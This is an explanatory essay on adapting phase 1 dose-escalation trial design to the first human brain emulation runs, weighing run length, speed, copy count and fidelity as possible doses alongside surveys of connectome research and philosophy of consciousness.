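# Applying phase 1 dose-escalation methods to the first human brain emulation runs

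## What brain emulation is and how a phase 1 trial works

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail. Nobody has yet made one of a human brain. If somebody does, the model may be a person, or enough like one to suffer, and whoever runs it will have to decide how long the first run should last, how detailed it should be and what would be a reason to stop. Medicine handles a roughly similar problem with phase 1 trials, in which researchers give a new drug to a few people for the first time, starting with a low dose and raising it by rules they fixed in advance. No trial protocol for human emulations appears to have been published, so applying this method to them relies on analogy.

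### From scan to run

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sharply distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target from the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the stored memory, or report that there isn't one.

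A model can meet this definition and still be a poor copy of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, usually called fidelity, as a separate quantity that researchers have to measure by comparing the model's predictions with a biological reference. They reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons in the original.

Researchers first record how neurons fire in a living brain and, in animals, switch some neurons on or off to see how others respond. They then map the brain's structure, a process that destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to each other. People then correct the software's mistakes. The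 resulting wiring diagram, or connectome, lacks much of the information a model needs, because electron microscopy captures very little about which receptors and ion channels are at each synapse, and these affect how strongly one neuron drives another.

Modellers then turn the diagram into equations. The simplest model neurons add up their inputs and fire when the total passes a threshold, while more elaborate ones simulate individual ion channels. Synapses may have fixed strengths or strengths that change with use, which learning requires. Where recordings exist, modellers adjust the unknown quantities until the model's activity matches them. Otherwise they have to infer those quantities from structure, which Zanichelli and colleagues warn leaves many of them unconstrained. Finally, modellers connect the model to a simulated or robotic body that provides sensory input and that the model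 can move.

A run is one continuous period during which a computer executes the emulation, and a snapshot is a stored state from which a run can start or restart. The donor is the person whose brain was scanned. Because the scan takes place after death, the donor must give any consent beforehand and cannot comment on the result.

### How far the work has come

The worm *C. elegans* has 300 neurons. Biologists published its first wiring diagram in 1986, and about ten more have followed. A model called BAAIWorm, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider a significant advance, came out in 2024, 38 years after the first diagram. It simulates 136 of the neurons in considerable detail and drives a simulated body with 96 muscles in a fairly lifelike zigzag crawl. Nobody has yet recorded 90% of the worm's neurons at once.

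In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a running model on it. As Zanichelli and colleagues describe it, the model had a single adjustable number, the strength of a synapse, which was the same throughout the brain. Shiu's group set that number so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron of the proboscis fire at about 80% of its maximum. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. This is impressive, but it is a test of two well-studied circuits, and the model's neurons stay silent at rest and have no gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells).

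The newest map, of a male fly, covers 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord, with the neck between them intact, and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Other groups are trying to produce behaviour from such maps. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses a complete fly connectome in the controller of a simulated body. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walks and grooms but cannot form a memory, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026).

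A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent head, so researchers can record the activity of more than 70,000 of them at once, but only about once a second. Microscopists have also imaged whole larval brains in enough detail to see synapses. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in September 2025, proofreaders were still correcting the wiring maps, and most models covered single circuits. One such model, covering about 3,000 brainstem neurons that hold the eyes in position, used the wiring of one fish and correctly predicted the pattern of responses in 20 others.

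A mouse brain has some 70 million neurons. The largest piece whose wiring has been densely mapped is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons and makes up 0.2% of the brain. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle, cites a model of 230,000 neurons in one column of that cortex. Tissue scatters light, so microscopes can resolve single cells only to a depth of about a millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that emulating a whole mouse brain will require learning to predict what neurons do from their structure and chemistry.

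The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest sample of it imaged at synaptic resolution is roughly one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, which surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation. The images filled 1.4 petabytes. Software found about 16,000 cells in the sample, and reviewers had fully proofread 104 of them by the first release. Images of a whole brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would need at least 2 zettabytes of storage, more than a million times as much. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that finishing the imaging within a decade would take some 30,000 electron microscopes.

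Models with as many neurons as a human brain already exist, and they can be mistaken for emulations. Lu and colleagues ran 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. They drew the connections from probabilities estimated from brain scans, so the model does not reproduce any particular person's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues class such efforts as feasibility studies. Stanford announced a different kind of project in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. By the definition above, that model would be a simulation, however good it became.

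In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates that full emulations of the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly were three to eight years away, and a human one a few decades away. These dates are uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues argue, on firmer ground, that recording a whole human brain cell by cell will probably remain impossible. The first human emulation would then rely on a great many inferred values that nobody had been able to check against the donor's own neurons, and the first run would be the first test of those values.

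### Why an emulation might be a research subject

United States rules on human research define a subject as a living individual, and laws on animal experiments cover living animals. An emulation probably falls outside both, so the case for protecting one has to rest on argument. The emulation reproduces the workings of the donor's brain at some level of detail. If the donor's pain, fear, memories and wishes came from those workings, and the emulation reproduces the workings in enough detail, it has those mental states too. It would then remember the donor's life and have opinions about what happens next, including whether the run should continue.

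In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed that researchers should assume an emulated system may have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. He called this the principle of assuming the most. An emulated mouse would get the care that a laboratory owes a real mouse, and most existing rules for animal research would still apply. He reasoned that neglecting a program that can feel is a worse mistake than protecting one that can't, because the first does real harm and the second only wastes effort. If *p* is the probability that the emulation can suffer, *H* the harm it would suffer without protection and *C* the burden of protecting it, a simple expected-value comparison favours protection when *pH* is greater than *C*. Sandberg's rule in effect sets *p* to 1. That is suitable when nobody knows how to estimate *p*, but it can be burdensome, and it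 leaves open how good a model must be before the rule applies. For a human emulation, *H* is harm to a person, so even a small *p* would justify a good deal of care.

Many people doubt that emulation will work at all. Nobody knows which biological details matter, and the candidates include glial cells, hormones and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once. Even in the worm, when Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons directly and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring. Different sets of parameters can also produce much the same overall activity, so a model may pass its tests for the wrong reasons. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that human understanding depends on processes that no computer can carry out, and if he is right, more detail would never help. For planning a trial, partial success is a greater worry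 than total failure, because total failure would create no one who could be harmed. A partly successful emulation could have working circuits for distress but lack some of the circuitry that would normally calm it. The technical doubts make this outcome more likely, which is a reason to go slowly.

The other doubt is whether an emulation would be conscious. John Searle argued in 1980 that simulating a brain on a computer would not produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch reach a similar conclusion from integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure; an ordinary computer has much the same structure whatever program it runs. David Chalmers gave the best-known opposing argument in 1995. He imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the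 same job, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If the parts could not support experience, it would either fade while the person sincerely insisted that it was as vivid as ever, or vanish when a single neuron was replaced. Chalmers found both implausible and concluded that experience depends on organisation rather than material. Tononi and Koch can accept artificial neurons made of suitable hardware and still deny that a program on a conventional machine is conscious, so they and Chalmers disagree about whether software has the relevant organisation or only describes it. The first run would not settle this, because a faithful emulation of someone who believed they were conscious would report being conscious on either view.

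### An ordinary phase 1 trial

A phase 1 trial mainly tests how much of a drug people can take safely and what the body does with it. Later phases mostly test whether the drug works. A typical phase 1 trial has 20 to 100 participants. Investigators choose the starting dose from animal and laboratory results, using either the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals (the NOAEL) or the lowest dose expected to have any effect in humans (the MABEL).

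The first part of the trial is usually a series of single ascending doses, tested in cohorts. A cohort is a small group of people on the same dose, often eight, of whom six might get the drug and two a placebo. Each person takes one dose and stays in the clinic while staff take blood samples, monitor the heart and record every complaint. Dosing then pauses while a review committee looks at the harms and the measured drug levels and decides whether to go up as planned, take a smaller step, repeat the dose in more people or end the trial. If the dose goes up, a new cohort gets it. The steps may double the dose early on and become smaller as the doses approach the range where investigators expect harms.

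Multiple ascending doses follow the single doses or overlap with the later ones. Each participant takes the drug repeatedly, perhaps daily for one or two weeks. This needs a separate series because drugs accumulate. If half the drug in the body remains when the next dose arrives, the peak level climbs towards 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which is twice the peak after a single dose, even though each dose is the same. Investigators therefore distinguish the dose, which they set, from the exposure, which is what the participant's body undergoes, and the committee monitors both.

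A dose-limiting toxicity is a harm that the protocol has defined in advance as counting against a higher dose. In cancer trials the definition usually draws on a standard scale that runs from grade 1, mild, to grade 5, death. Many harms of grade 3 or above count if they appear within the observation window, commonly the first three or four weeks of treatment. The maximum tolerated dose is then the highest dose at which the probability of such a harm stays at or below a chosen target:

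MTD = the largest dose *d* for which P(dose-limiting toxicity at *d*) ≤ *θ*

with *θ* typically somewhere between 0.2 and 0.33. Investigators never see this probability directly. They estimate it from a handful of people, in many trials by the 3+3 rule, which treats patients three at a time.

A target as high as one in three would be unacceptable for most drugs. Cancer trials use it because their participants have usually run out of standard treatments. Most other phase 1 trials enrol healthy volunteers, who are paid but get no medical benefit. Ethics committees accept only mild, temporary harms to these volunteers, and a single serious reaction that appears to be caused by the drug will normally halt dosing. Such trials are often not designed to find a maximum tolerated dose, and end without finding one. Emanuel and colleagues (2015) pooled trials in more than 11,000 healthy participants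 and found serious adverse events in about 0.3% and no deaths. The older cancer drugs poison dividing cells, including healthy ones, and doctors assumed that a dose too low to cause harm would also be too low to treat the cancer. Horstmann and colleagues (2005) looked at nearly 12,000 participants in phase 1 cancer trials in the United States and found that tumours shrank or disappeared in about one in ten, and that the treatment killed about one in 200.

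It is unclear whether an emulation should be grouped with cancer patients or with healthy volunteers. A dying donor who hoped to continue as an emulation had something to gain and might reasonably have accepted a cancer patient's risks. But the subject of the run is the emulation, which has no disease that a longer or faster run would treat, so the healthy-volunteer standard seems like the better starting point. One could fairly argue for starting a risky run because the emulation would otherwise not run at all, but that argument is much weaker as a reason to raise the dose once a safe run is under way.

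### What dose escalation takes for granted

The whole procedure leans on four assumptions, which investigators rarely need to state because for most drugs they are near enough true.

Dose escalation requires doses that can be ranked from lowest to highest. This is easy with one drug, since 10 milligrams is more than 5. It is harder in trials of two drugs together, because researchers can't tell from the amounts alone whether 10 milligrams of the first drug with 5 of the second is a higher or lower dose than 5 of the first with 10 of the second. An emulation has several settings that researchers could change at once, so they would face the same difficulty.

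Dose escalation also assumes that harm rises with dose, or at least does not fall. Otherwise investigators cannot use a safe result at a low dose to judge higher ones, and the low dose may not be the safest place to start. Older cancer drugs fit this assumption well, but some newer antibodies that act through the immune system do not. In an early trial of nivolumab, investigators raised the dose from 0.1 to 10 milligrams per kilogram without reaching a maximum tolerated dose. Anaesthetics are a clearer exception, because a light dose can agitate a patient whom a deeper dose would keep still.

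A review committee can weigh only the harms that have appeared by the day it meets. A rash from a drug will show up in time, but scarring from radiotherapy may take months or years to develop, so a trial with a four-week observation window would pass a dose that later turned out to be too high.

Finally, participants have to be similar enough to one another, and to the people who come after them, for results from a few to apply to the rest. Even then, small cohorts miss many harms. If a dose seriously harms 30% of people, a cohort of three will show no harm about one time in three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). If it harms 10%, a cohort of six will show none slightly more than half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Investigators accept these odds because evidence accumulates from cohort to cohort, but this works only if the participants are broadly alike. Genes that affect how fast the liver breaks down a drug can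 undermine this assumption by giving two people on the same dose very different exposures. Emulations could strain it in a new way, because several runs from one snapshot would start out identical and be easy to compare with each other, but together might provide little evidence about a second donor.

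## Run length, speed and number of copies as the dose

A quantity must meet four conditions to work as the dose in an escalation trial. Researchers must be able to set it, its values must have a clear order, harm must change in a known direction as it increases, and its scale must start low enough to allow a small first step. Milligrams of a single drug normally meet all four. For an emulation, the quantities a laboratory could most easily increase are how long it runs, how fast it runs and how many copies run at once.

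### Run length

Researchers can halt a program after any number of steps, and a ten-minute run contains a one-minute run, along with anything that happened to the subject in that minute. The chance of at least one dose-limiting event therefore cannot fall as the run gets longer. Drug doses are different, because a person on 10 milligrams does not first live through the effects of 5. If the risk were 1% in every minute (an invented figure), the chance of at least one event would be about 10% over ten minutes and 45% over an hour. The first minute may well be the most dangerous, because the subject has just woken in a strange body. If so, the total risk would rise more slowly after that.

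The first step can also be very short. A single update of the model typically covers a millisecond of simulated time or less, which is probably too short to contain any experience. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen describes experiments by Herzog and colleagues suggesting that conscious vision refreshes about every 450 milliseconds. If that is right and also applies to emulations, a 200-millisecond run might not contain one complete new moment of visual experience, while a ten-second run would contain about 22. The evidence for such discrete moments is disputed, so these numbers are a rough guide to scale and not a safety threshold.

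### Speed

"Ten minutes" could mean ten minutes in the laboratory or ten minutes for the subject. The two are related by

subjective time = speed factor × wall-clock time

so a run of ten minutes at 100 times real speed contains 1,000 subjective minutes, or 16.7 hours.

| Speed factor | Subjective time in a ten-minute run | Subjective time before help that takes five minutes | Wall-clock time for one subjective hour |
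|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 h 40 min | 8 h 20 min | 36 s |
| 10 | 1 h 40 min | 50 min | 6 min |
| 1 | 10 min | 5 min | 1 h |
| 0.1 | 1 min | 30 s | 10 h |
| 0.01 | 6 s | 3 s | 100 h |

Pharmacologists distinguish peak concentration, the highest level a drug reaches in the blood, from total exposure, the area under the curve of concentration against time. The same amount of drug can produce a high, brief peak or a low, long plateau, and which is worse depends on the harm. Vancomycin, an antibiotic, can make patients flush and itch if a nurse infuses it too quickly, though most tolerate the same amount over an hour or more. The risk of heart damage from the cancer drug doxorubicin depends largely on the total a patient has received over the years.

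Subjective time corresponds to total exposure in a drug trial. The closest analogue of peak concentration would be how bad the worst moment is, and speed does not obviously affect that. If the simulated body and surroundings speed up along with the brain, signals reach each neuron in the same order and at the same simulated intervals at any speed. A faster run then fits more experience into each hour of laboratory time without making any moment more intense.

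This changes once the subject deals with anything outside the computer. A researcher's five-second sentence would last more than eight subjective minutes at 100 times real speed, and half a second at a tenth of real speed. Software could store speech and play it back at the subject's pace, but a fast subject would still wait a very long time for each answer.

When something goes wrong, higher speed does harm mainly by making the subject wait longer for help. Suppose an emulation becomes distressed and the staff take five minutes to respond. At 100 times real speed, the subject endures 8 hours 20 minutes of distress before help comes. At a tenth of real speed, it endures 30 seconds. Speed in this respect is like the rate of a drip, since a slower rate delivers less before someone stops it.

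Slowing the emulation shortens distress only up to a point, because some of the delay before a stop may be in simulated time. Software might need to observe the subject's activity for a while before it could recognise distress. If that takes *a* in subjective time and the staff then take *d* in real time to act, the distress lasts *a* + *kd* in subjective time, where *k* is the speed factor. With invented values of ten seconds for *a* and five minutes for *d*, it lasts 40 seconds at a tenth of real speed, 13 seconds at a hundredth and just over 10 at a thousandth. An automatic stop that acted within one second would shorten distress more than most reductions in speed would. Even at 100 times real speed, it would keep the distress under two minutes.

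Very slow runs also have a practical drawback. At a hundredth of real speed, a subjective week takes nearly two years, so few harms that develop slowly would appear within any workable observation period.

On the hardware used so far, researchers would have to run emulations slowly. Yamazaki's group ran one of the largest simulations described by Zanichelli and colleagues, a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K supercomputer. It ran 578 times slower than real time. At that speed, a five-minute delay would amount to about half a subjective second, and one subjective hour would take 24 days. Lu and colleagues' whole-brain model was faster but still at least 65 times slower than real time, and its speed varied almost twofold in tests at three firing rates. If an emulation's speed also varied with its activity, multiplying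 wall-clock time by a nominal speed factor would give the wrong exposure, and researchers would have to count simulated seconds directly.

Both models used simple neurons, and a more detailed emulation would run even slower on the same machines. At this scale, memory and the links between processors are bigger obstacles than raw calculating power. It would be unwise to rely on these limits as a safeguard, because a human emulation may be decades away, and by then the available machines may be able to run it much faster than real time. Mogensen cites an estimate that electronic circuits can carry signals millions of times faster than neurons do. A protocol should therefore state the speed rather than let the hardware determine it.

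The team should also state the time step, which is how far the simulation advances in each update. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that halving the time step typically doubles the computation. On the same machine, a team could therefore double the speed by doubling the time step, with some loss of accuracy. Storing numbers with fewer digits also reduces computation. Either change would alter the subject as well as the speed, so if harm then appeared, nobody could tell whether the alteration or the higher speed had caused it.

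### Whether suffering scales with simulated time

The arithmetic so far treats eight simulated hours of distress as at least as bad as eight ordinary ones. Jason Schukraft defended a similar assumption for animals in a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He argued that animals whose minds work faster have more subjective moments per second, so a second of pain contains more suffering for them, other things equal. He estimated that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many such moments per second as humans, and put the chance of morally relevant differences between species at about 70%. The feeling that a dull afternoon drags isn't evidence that people have more subjective moments per second when bored, because music doesn't sound slower to them then.

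Schukraft argues by analogy with intensity that duration should be measured from the subject's side. If the same electric shock hurts one person more than another, what matters is how much it hurts, not the strength of the current. Mogensen replied in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* (2024), a plain-language summary of his paper, that the shock example shows we should attend to the sensation instead of the stimulus. For duration, that means asking how long the pain lasts instead of how long the current flowed, and a clock can measure both. He put the chance of morally relevant differences at 10–30%. He doubted that the rate at which a mind runs matters in itself, but he was no more doubtful than Schukraft that minds run at different rates.

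Mogensen's case depends on what felt duration is. On one theory, time seems to slow when thoughts speed up relative to outside events, as people report after car accidents. Mogensen finds it hard to see why a pain should be worse because the thoughts accompanying it move faster. On another theory, felt duration depends on the number of discrete frames that make up an experience. More frames might mean more pain if each were a brief flash followed by a gap of unconsciousness, because faster flashes would fill more of the time. But the amount of pain would then still depend on clock time, and the increase would be limited. If a flash lasts *x* and a gap lasts *y*, closing all the gaps multiplies the pain by at most 1 + *y*/*x*. With flashes and gaps of equal length, even a mind running a million times faster could suffer only twice as much per second.

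Many people think the best argument against measuring pleasure and pain by clock time comes from emulation. Mogensen imagines that probes record every event in the nervous system of a woman called Simone throughout her life, and that computers later replay the recording at various speeds. One replay takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but they feel the same from the inside, so people say they must contain the same amount of pleasure and pain. Mogensen responds with a mind that feels one constant pain and remembers nothing beyond a few milliseconds. The pain lasts one second in one case and two in another. Each instant *t* of the shorter pain matches an instant 2*t* of the longer, and the mind could not tell them apart, but the longer pain is worse. So experiences can match moment by moment and still differ in how bad they are.

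This defeats the general principle but is less convincing about Simone. Her slower life contains no additional thoughts, memories or moments of hoping the pain will stop. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics that defends subjective time against Mogensen, argues that slowing all the processes of a conscious simulation must slow its experience too, because otherwise the subject could experience a conversation before it took place. That is a good reason to think felt time and clock time can differ, but it does not establish which of them is the right measure of suffering.

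Whether a trial is safer at slow or fast speeds depends on whether suffering is measured in simulated time or clock time. A nightmare that lasts ten simulated minutes is equally bad at every speed if simulated time counts. If clock time counts, running it at a hundredth of real speed turns it into 16.7 hours of suffering. Distress that lasts until staff step in after five minutes of clock time is equally long by the clock at any speed, but its simulated duration grows with the speed factor. Running slower than real time can therefore only help if simulated time counts and only hurt if clock time counts, and running faster does the reverse. A committee that wanted to limit the worst case on both views would choose real speed.

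With a computer that can run the emulation in real time, researchers could do better by repeatedly running it for one second and halting it for nine, which gives an average speed factor of 0.1. Provided that the subject experiences nothing while the program is halted, the nightmare then lasts ten minutes on both views, and the five-minute delay adds 30 seconds on both. A reader of Mogensen's summary suggested that slowed computers already work somewhat like this. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between steps without slowing the signals inside it, and the wait may matter no more than a spell of unconsciousness. The suggestion fits a fast machine that is deliberately slowed, but it fits the K supercomputer less well, because that simulation was slow for lack of capacity and the machine was working almost all the time.

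Speed does not work as a dose because people disagree about whether raising it increases or reduces harm. Researchers would do better to hold speed constant, at real time if the hardware allows, and increase run length in simulated time, while also recording each run's duration in real time.

### Number of copies

The number of copies cannot start small, because the lowest setting is one whole subject and the next is two. Adding copies also does not affect the subjects already running. If ten branches start from one snapshot and have no contact, each has the same ten minutes it would have had alone. Running more copies therefore enlarges the cohort without raising the dose, just as a clinic would by giving 10 milligrams to ten people instead of one.

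More copies would presumably mean more experience in total, but philosophers disagree about whether this holds for exact copies. Two reliable computers that start the same brain model in the same virtual surroundings will pass through identical states in lockstep. Nick Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asked whether this would produce two streams of experience or a single stream with a spare physical basis. He called the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and argued for Duplication. If Unification were true, running an exact copy of a brain in severe pain would add no suffering. In an infinite universe, which the cosmological data of the time made quite likely, every possible brain state would already exist somewhere, so under Unification nobody could ever cause any pain.

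Bostrom found only one author, Zuboff, who had explicitly taken the other side. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with surgeons swapping them piece by piece until each lay where the other had been. The owner of one brain never seems to move, so Zuboff concluded that the owner must have been in both places from the start. Bostrom pointed out that this puzzle is about where a person is, and that it is compatible with two streams of experience throughout.

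Bostrom's arguments show that Unification is very hard to accept, but not that it is false. A trial does not need to settle the question. An exact copy would reveal nothing that the first run did not, so even a modest chance that Duplication is true is reason enough not to make one. Once two branches receive different inputs, their experiences differ, so Unification no longer gives any reason to count them as one.

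Engineers could create exact copies unintentionally, for instance by keeping a backup machine running in step with the main one. Bostrom's analysis helps to decide when this adds a subject. He imagines splitting a computer in two by sliding insulation down the middle of every wire. While current can still cross between the halves, they act as one machine. Once the insulation is in place, each half could respond to a different input in its own way, and there are two minds. Doubling each tiny component and immediately merging the outputs does not create a second mind, because a single logic gate does too little to support experience. By this reasoning, spare components do not add a subject, but a complete, independent backup does. Two machines that constantly correct each other are an intermediate case.

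Bostrom argues that hardware with unreliable or partly separated components could produce a fractional quantity of experience, such as 0.85 of a stream. The subject would notice no difference, but there would be less of the experience, just as there is less pain when one person is in pain than when two are. In theory this would allow a first step smaller than one subject, but it would require building an unreliable computer and relying on chance for it to run without errors.

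Replays raise the same problem as backups. If an engineer ran the same painful five minutes twenty times to find a software fault, Duplication would imply 100 minutes of pain, although no subject would remember more than five. In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom (2018) suggested that something like the "three Rs" of animal research might guide work on digital subjects. One of them, reduction, means getting comparable information from fewer animals. For an emulation, that would include studying a recording of the first run before computing it again.

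A protocol needs separate figures for each individual's exposure and for the total across all copies. Ten separate ten-minute runs have the same total as a single 100-minute run, but only the single run could reveal a harm that takes an hour to develop, and only its subject would have to bear that harm. Both figures are also needed when a run branches. If a subject runs for 30 minutes and researchers then continue two branches from a stored snapshot for ten minutes each, each branch has 40 minutes of experience, but the computer has produced only 50 minutes in total because the first 30 happened once. A limit on individual exposure should apply to the 40 minutes, and a limit on the total to the 50.

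## Fidelity as the dose, and why a cruder emulation may be worse off

Instead of lengthening runs of the same model, researchers could keep every run short and start with a rough model of the donor's brain, adding detail as long as nothing went wrong. The trial could then go through the worst cases before it reached the good ones. The approach still sounds cautious, because a rough model seems less likely to be conscious.

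### What researchers can vary

The 2008 roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford sorts brain models into eleven levels of detail. Level 1 includes only abstract information processing, and level 11 includes quantum interactions between molecules. Level 4 includes each neuron's firing properties and each synapse's changing state. Level 5 adds ion channels and the voltages across cell membranes, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. An informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap suggested that emulation would require levels 4 to 6, but two participants suspected that the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, which include the states and positions of protein complexes.

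All of this assumes that there is a level below which detail stops mattering. A programmer can emulate an old computer without modelling the currents in its chips, because the logic does not depend on their exact size. Sandberg and Bostrom call this independence scale separation. Turbulent fluids lack it, so nobody can predict their large movements without simulating the small ones. The roadmap accepts that emulation is infeasible if brains lack it too. In *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview for the research nonprofit MIRI, Koene objected that the roadmap dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data. It did not explicitly address system identification, which means using a component's inputs and outputs to work out the rules it follows. Koene considers that problem fundamental to any question about levels.

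Two models at the same level can still differ a good deal, depending on modelling choices that Linssen and Koene describe. Tracing software misses some synapses, and giving it more computing time finds more of them, with diminishing returns. A detailed model neuron may consist of thousands of compartments, small segments that the computer treats separately. Merging them saves computation but gradually increases the error, and there is no established rule for when to stop. The modeller can also choose a longer or shorter time step. Computers normally store each number in 64 bits, but some neural models use 8, and a few use only 1.

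These settings do not combine into a single scale. A model with 1,000 compartments per neuron and 8-bit numbers may be better or worse than one with 100 compartments and 64-bit numbers, and Linssen and Koene see no way to tell in advance. Researchers can rank two models with some confidence only when one is at least as good on every setting. If four settings have three values each, there are 81 possible models, but a series in which each model improves on the one before can include at most nine. Trials of drug combinations have the same difficulty, and statisticians have developed special designs for them. With emulations, more detail can also make a model less accurate. A level 5 model needs values for the ion channels in every neuron, and if most of those are guesses, it may match the brain less well than a level 4 model fitted to recordings.

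### Fidelity as a profile

Linssen and Koene avoid some of this by defining fidelity as how closely the emulation's results match the donor's across a battery of tests, some of the network and some of the person. The network tests compare, for example, how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are and how closely groups of neurons synchronise their firing. The tests of the person come mostly from psychology. In an N-back test, for instance, the subject watches a series of letters and responds whenever one matches the letter N places earlier. Other tests would check particular memories from the donor's life or the donor's professional skills.

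The emulation should score the same as its donor, not as high as possible. If the donor was dyslexic, the emulation should be dyslexic too, and one that reads fluently has lower fidelity. The result is a profile, and averaging it into one number could hide what a safety committee most needs to know. An emulation that is slightly worse than its donor at everything could have the same average as one that matches its donor except that it can't calm down after a fright.

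Much of the profile would be hard to fill in for a first human subject. The donor can take the psychological tests before death, but nobody will have recorded all of the donor's neurons, so most network tests would have to compare the emulation with brain scans or with people in general. Linssen and Koene add that uploading would change a person's desires and goals, which they see as a reason to test straight after the upload. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, argues that even an emulation of a specific person's mind would develop differently from its original over time. The roadmap accepts that noise and chaos may send an emulation down a different path, provided the original might have taken it. One mismatched answer therefore means little unless researchers know how much the donor's own answers varied from day to day. There is no standard battery of tests, and Linssen and Koene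 regard even a comprehensive one as necessary but not sufficient.

Linssen and Koene are more concrete about what low fidelity could do to someone. Neuroscientists think that memories reside in the connections between neurons, so missed synapses could cause retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. Missing 1% of the synapses in a map the size of the fruit fly's would leave 500,000 gaps, and their effect would depend partly on whether they were scattered or concentrated in one circuit. If the time step is too long, neurons fire together when they should not, though this error gradually disappears as the step gets shorter. Excessive synchrony is a feature of epileptic seizures in living brains. Linssen and Koene do not predict seizures, but they do suggest that cheap emulations might be prone to mental disorders, including some unknown in nature.

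They also warn that a long run at too low a fidelity could damage the model, and that the operator could be liable. They do not explain how the damage would happen, but learning is one plausible route. If synapses change with use and the activity is wrong, the errors become part of the stored brain, and switching to a shorter time step later would not remove them. A fidelity that is harmless for a minute could therefore be harmful over a month. Linssen and Koene suggest that regulations on minimum fidelity could serve as a kind of human rights law for emulations.

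### A harm curve with a hump

Suppose engineers built models of one brain at every fidelity from almost none to nearly perfect. The crudest would be a handful of equations, with nobody there to hurt. The best would be much like a healthy person, who might be shocked at where they had woken up but could think, ask questions and calm down. Some models in between would be complete enough to feel something, but so flawed that the feeling would be terrible. Harm would be zero at the lowest fidelity, peak somewhere in the middle and then fall, though not to zero.

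This shape comes from multiplying two probabilities. If *f* is fidelity, then

risk of severe distress at *f* = P(the model can suffer at *f*) × P(severe distress at *f*, if it can suffer)

As fidelity rises, the model is more likely to be able to suffer, but a model that can suffer is probably less likely to be in severe distress, because fewer things are wrong with it. The overall chance of severe distress is the product of these two probabilities, so it can be low at both low and high fidelity and high in between.

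Nobody has measured such a curve, but several writers have worried about its middle. Sandberg warned in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed early scans could lead to "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". Metzinger (2013) asks readers to imagine sitting on an ethics committee that receives a proposal to breed infants with particular cognitive and emotional deficits, for urgent scientific reasons. Approving a series of half-working human emulations would be uncomfortably similar. Metzinger holds that nobody should risk creating conscious suffering in artificial agents without good reasons. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) describes a related worry among philosophers, that engineering errors could cause suffering on a vast scale without researchers noticing.

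An example with five levels shows what stepwise escalation would do. All the figures are invented.

| Fidelity level | Chance the model can suffer | Chance of severe distress if it can | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |

Suppose a committee accepts a risk of up to 10% and tests three subjects at each level, and that the subjects' outcomes are independent. The trial has an 88% chance of passing levels 1 and 2 without any severe distress. This is very weak evidence that level 3 is safe, since the early models were safe mainly because they contained nobody. At level 3, the chance that at least one of three subjects suffers severely is 66%. If that happens, the committee stops and names level 2 as the maximum tolerated dose, even though the level 2 model is 95% likely to contain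 nobody and the highest level with an acceptable risk is level 5.

Continuing through the levels would not be much better. Running one subject at each of the five levels would produce an average of 0.59 cases of severe distress, 13 times the 0.045 expected from running a single subject at level 5.

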